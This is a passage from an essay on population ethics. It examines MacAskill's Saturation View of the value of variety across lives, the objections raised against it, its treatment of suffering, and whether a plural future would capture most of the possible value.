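where *x* is the amount of welfare of one kind and the limit is 1. Halfway to the limit, this differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000. In ordinary life, then, the Saturation View would give almost the same advice as adding up everyone's welfare.

The toy case also counts two lives as either the same kind or different kinds, so a copy of the gardener with different curtains would be a new kind and earn another half a point. MacAskill finds a similar problem in a story by Scott Alexander, in which God says that two people with identical experiences of total bliss are one person. If that were true, the best future would contain a vast number of almost identical lives that differed only in details such as their curtains.

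The full theory therefore uses distance. MacAskill imagines a map of every possible type of experience, with similar types close together. Each experience adds its welfare to its own point on the map and usually something to nearby points. The value of the world is

∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*).

Here *s* is a point on the map, *I*⁺(*s*) is the happiness accumulated there, and *I*⁻(*s*) is the suffering. The function *φ* rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens out. *C*(*s*) is the most a point can contribute, and *μ* measures the size of each region. The gardener with new curtains is very close to the original on the map, so she adds hardly more than an exact copy would.

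No single kind of experience can affect the whole map. MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine squares, each worth at most 1, on which a high-welfare experience affects its own square and every square touching it. A kind in the middle of one edge affects six squares, so endless copies of it approach a value of 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

### Does anyone gain from the variety?

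Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the variety. Replacing three copies of the gardener with the original trio makes two lives worse, at 9 and 8 instead of 10, and none better.

MacAskill accepts this. He says his claim is about the pattern of the whole world, and that anyone who thinks wilderness, art or knowledge has value of its own must violate the Pareto principle too. This won't persuade someone who thinks nothing matters except how well individual lives go.

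MacAskill argues that if variety is good within a life, utilitarians should expect it to be good across lives as well, because they already hold that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. He says most of us would not choose to spend an extremely long life repeating our single best moment, even with a guarantee against boredom. In a varied life, nearly every moment is a little worse than the best one, yet we don't think that is unfair.

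A person with a varied life can remember it and enjoy the contrasts, but nobody remembers all the lives in the universe. A fairer comparison would remove memory. A LessWrong commenter on *The Saturation View* imagines choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either, and would pick the amazing one whatever had happened before. If most people agree, their wish for variety within a life depends on memory and gives little support to variety across different people's lives.

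*Population ethics and the value of variety* also uses thought experiments about amnesia, with more mixed results. Eating the same ice cream on two days and forgetting the first seems about twice as good as eating it once. It is less clear that watching a great film twice this way is twice as good as watching it once. For a musician, writing a song, forgetting it and writing the same song again seems horrifying. These cases suggest that variety matters a great deal for discovery and creation, where the aim is to do something new, and very little for simple pleasures.

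A commenter there asks whether we should rescue eleven identical people or ten different ones. It would be reasonable to favour the eleven because there are more of them. In the toy case, rescuing the ten would be about five times as valuable, but with the slow saturation that MacAskill prefers, rescuing the eleven would be better. His view therefore discounts identical people less than it first appears to, at least until there are vast numbers of them.

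Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's EA Forum post, thinks the intuition counts variety twice. People who picture the uniform world imagine being bored in it, but a welfare level of 10 already reflects any boredom. MacAskill answers that most people would still want variety after setting boredom aside. Lammens doubts that anyone can set it aside, because no one has had an experience that stayed equally good forever.

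MacAskill concedes that people who think the uniform world is best will probably not be persuaded, and asks them to consider the other problems with simply adding up welfare. For example, it implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any utopia, which is the Repugnant Conclusion that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have more in total than a billion people with a welfare of 100 each.

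### When suffering repeats

MacAskill thinks his view is weakest on suffering. In the toy case, suppose ten people have already suffered the same torture. An eleventh victim makes the world worse by only 1/2,048 of a point, so one new kind of pleasure worth a thousandth of a point would outweigh the eleventh torture. Tobias Häberli, another reader of MacAskill's post, objects that torture is just as bad for the victim even if other people have already been through it.

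Slow saturation only postpones the problem until the number of similar victims is astronomical. The obvious alternative is to let suffering add up without limit. But happiness would still have a limit, so a large enough amount of suffering would outweigh every possible utopia, and even a minute chance of it would dominate every decision. In an extreme example from MacAskill, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could, under this approach, be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a vanishingly small chance of a large enough number of lives just short of being worth living.

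He also argues that other views share the problem. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to contain enormous suffering already. You can do nothing, or choose a plan that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, and the suffering universe is close enough to it, the trillion lives make almost no difference and the plan has the higher expected value. MacAskill concludes that everyone must accept something like this, let tiny probabilities dominate their decisions, or stop maximising expected value.

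It is also unclear whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. A reader called JKM pointed out that the argument for varied joys sounds wrong when applied to torture, where one just wants less pain. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with many tortures is worse than a hell with one, but he offers a version of the view in which all suffering counts as a single kind, so variety would make no difference. However, if there were still a limit on how bad suffering could be in total, a large enough disaster would make all other suffering matter less, even suffering unrelated to it.

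### Who draws the map?

Suppose a world contains ten painters, each with a different style. The toy formula gives them a score of 0.999 if "painter" counts as one kind of life, and 5 if each style counts as a separate kind. The people and their welfare are the same in both cases, so the score depends on how someone classifies them.

MacAskill leaves open whether an independent idea of similarity could determine the map. By default, he treats the map as a mathematical structure chosen to give plausible verdicts. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who draws the map to fit his own intuitions will get the results he wants. Its own reason for valuing variety is that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". On this account, a mind that already knew the best way to live would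 have less need of variety, but the essay argues that no mind could know this in advance.

The map matters most when MacAskill tries to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He assumes that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the map, so no number of them could match a varied utopia. Lammens calls this wishful thinking because barely good lives might be more diverse than excellent ones. The LessWrong commenter suspects that the number of distinct possible experiences is so large that 10²⁰ barely good lives could differ enough from one another to outweigh 10⁷ excellent ones.

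MacAskill replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good version. He also argues that our judgements about value should decide which differences are worth having. That is consistent, but it weakens the view as an explanation. If we draw the map so that a world of barely good lives scores badly, we can't use that score to explain why the world is bad.

Lives that mix great joy with almost as much pain are a further difficulty, because they can be as varied as anyone likes and still be barely worth living. MacAskill leans towards applying his formula to separate experiences rather than to whole lives. He accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could then be better than a utopia, and doesn't find this repugnant.

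On any such view, the value of a new life also depends on who else exists. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, by Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, criticised a different theory partly because it made the value of adding a life depend on seemingly irrelevant other lives. Häberli raises the same worry about the Saturation View, and adds that we will probably never know whether distant aliens have experiences like ours. MacAskill answers that such aliens would affect the value of a new life only if they were very similar to us and extremely numerous. He thinks that if exact replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times, we would have a good reason to create something else.

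An infinite universe would make this more pressing. If it is random enough, every kind of life already exists infinitely many times, so nothing anyone did could improve the world. MacAskill prefers to solve this by letting each additional good life add an infinitely small amount of value, which would break ties between worlds that are otherwise equally good. Helping people would then still have some value, but we could no longer expect a more varied future to be better by more than an infinitely small amount.

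### How much of the best future a plural world would capture

A plural civilisation could be very good and still fall far short of the best possible future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure this gap on a scale where extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion happy people live at any one time, are free to choose among many cultures, and have ended war.

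On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Someone with this view would prefer a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise to a guaranteed common-sense utopia that stayed in our solar system.

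Size alone would not make a future the best possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all the others. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their next most intense. If such differences are large, how each galaxy is used matters a great deal.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plural civilisation fills all 20 billion galaxies. It devotes 1% of them to the best possible use, worth 100 points a galaxy, and the rest to other good things worth 1 point each. Its total is 39.8 billion points, while a universe devoted entirely to the best use would have 2,000 billion. On a linear view, the plural civilisation captures about 2% of the value available.

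Suppose instead that value has a limit, and that *x* billion points are worth *x*/(*x* + 1). The plural civilisation then scores 0.975 and the uniform one 0.9995, so the plural civilisation captures about 98% of what was possible. Each galaxy has the same number of points on both views, which differ only in how much value additional points add. In their own illustrative comparison, Moorhouse and MacAskill value a common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one.

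However, they don't think a limit usually makes a good enough future easy to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any number of distant civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again almost linear. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, much depends on how the view treats harm. Suppose one star system of happy people gets halfway to the limit on goodness, and one star system of misery gets halfway to an equal limit on badness. A civilisation that filled every reachable star system with happy people, but had one star system's worth of misery scattered among them, would then score at most half the maximum.

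A bounded view can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then a future with a million galaxies of happiness, a million equally intense galaxies of misery and one small utopia would count as mostly great, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe. They conclude that a wide range of good futures would count as mostly great only on a narrow and rather implausible group of views.

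The Saturation View is demanding in another way. If it is right, even a joyful and diverse civilisation would miss most of the possible value if all its members resembled humans, because the other possible kinds of valuable life would be missing. MacAskill also worries that free people could create a monoculture without anyone planning it. If everyone looked for the best life and found the same one, the world would be much less valuable even though each person had chosen well. He suggests that people who valued variety might agree to live in different ways, much as people agree to pay for a park that nobody would build alone.

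Linear views can make some compromises easy. Someone who wanted as much hedonium as possible could leave the Milky Way to humans and give up only one part in 20 billion of what they wanted. Humans who thought that value levelled off quickly might feel they had kept nearly everything. Someone who wanted as many kinds of life as possible would find it harder to settle for one galaxy, since it might not have room for enough of them.

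### What evidence could not settle

Some of these disputes depend on discoverable facts. Engineers might find that thousands of very different minds produce equal amounts of pleasure from the same energy, in which case even a strict hedonist would have no reason to prefer a monoculture. Surveys can measure how many people share the intuition that variety is better, but not whether the majority is right. MacAskill is commissioning research of this kind on how people judge rollercoaster lives.

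The LessWrong commenter suspects that the choice between adding up welfare and the Saturation View is a factual question that a solution to the problem of consciousness would answer. Such a solution might tell us whether a thousand copies of a program have a thousand experiences or only one, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning to make hedonium. But it would not tell us whether later copies are worth as much as the first. Even if Thornley and MacAskill agreed that there were a thousand experiences, and about exactly how happy each copy was, they could still disagree about whether the world would be better with other kinds of life in it.

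The anti-realist case for hedonium is hard to test, even though it is a claim about what people would want if they understood hedonium. Volunteers could experience something close to peak bliss and then say whether they wanted the whole universe to be like that. But if they said yes, they could have learned how good the experience was, or the experience could have changed what they wanted, and we couldn't tell from their answer which had happened.
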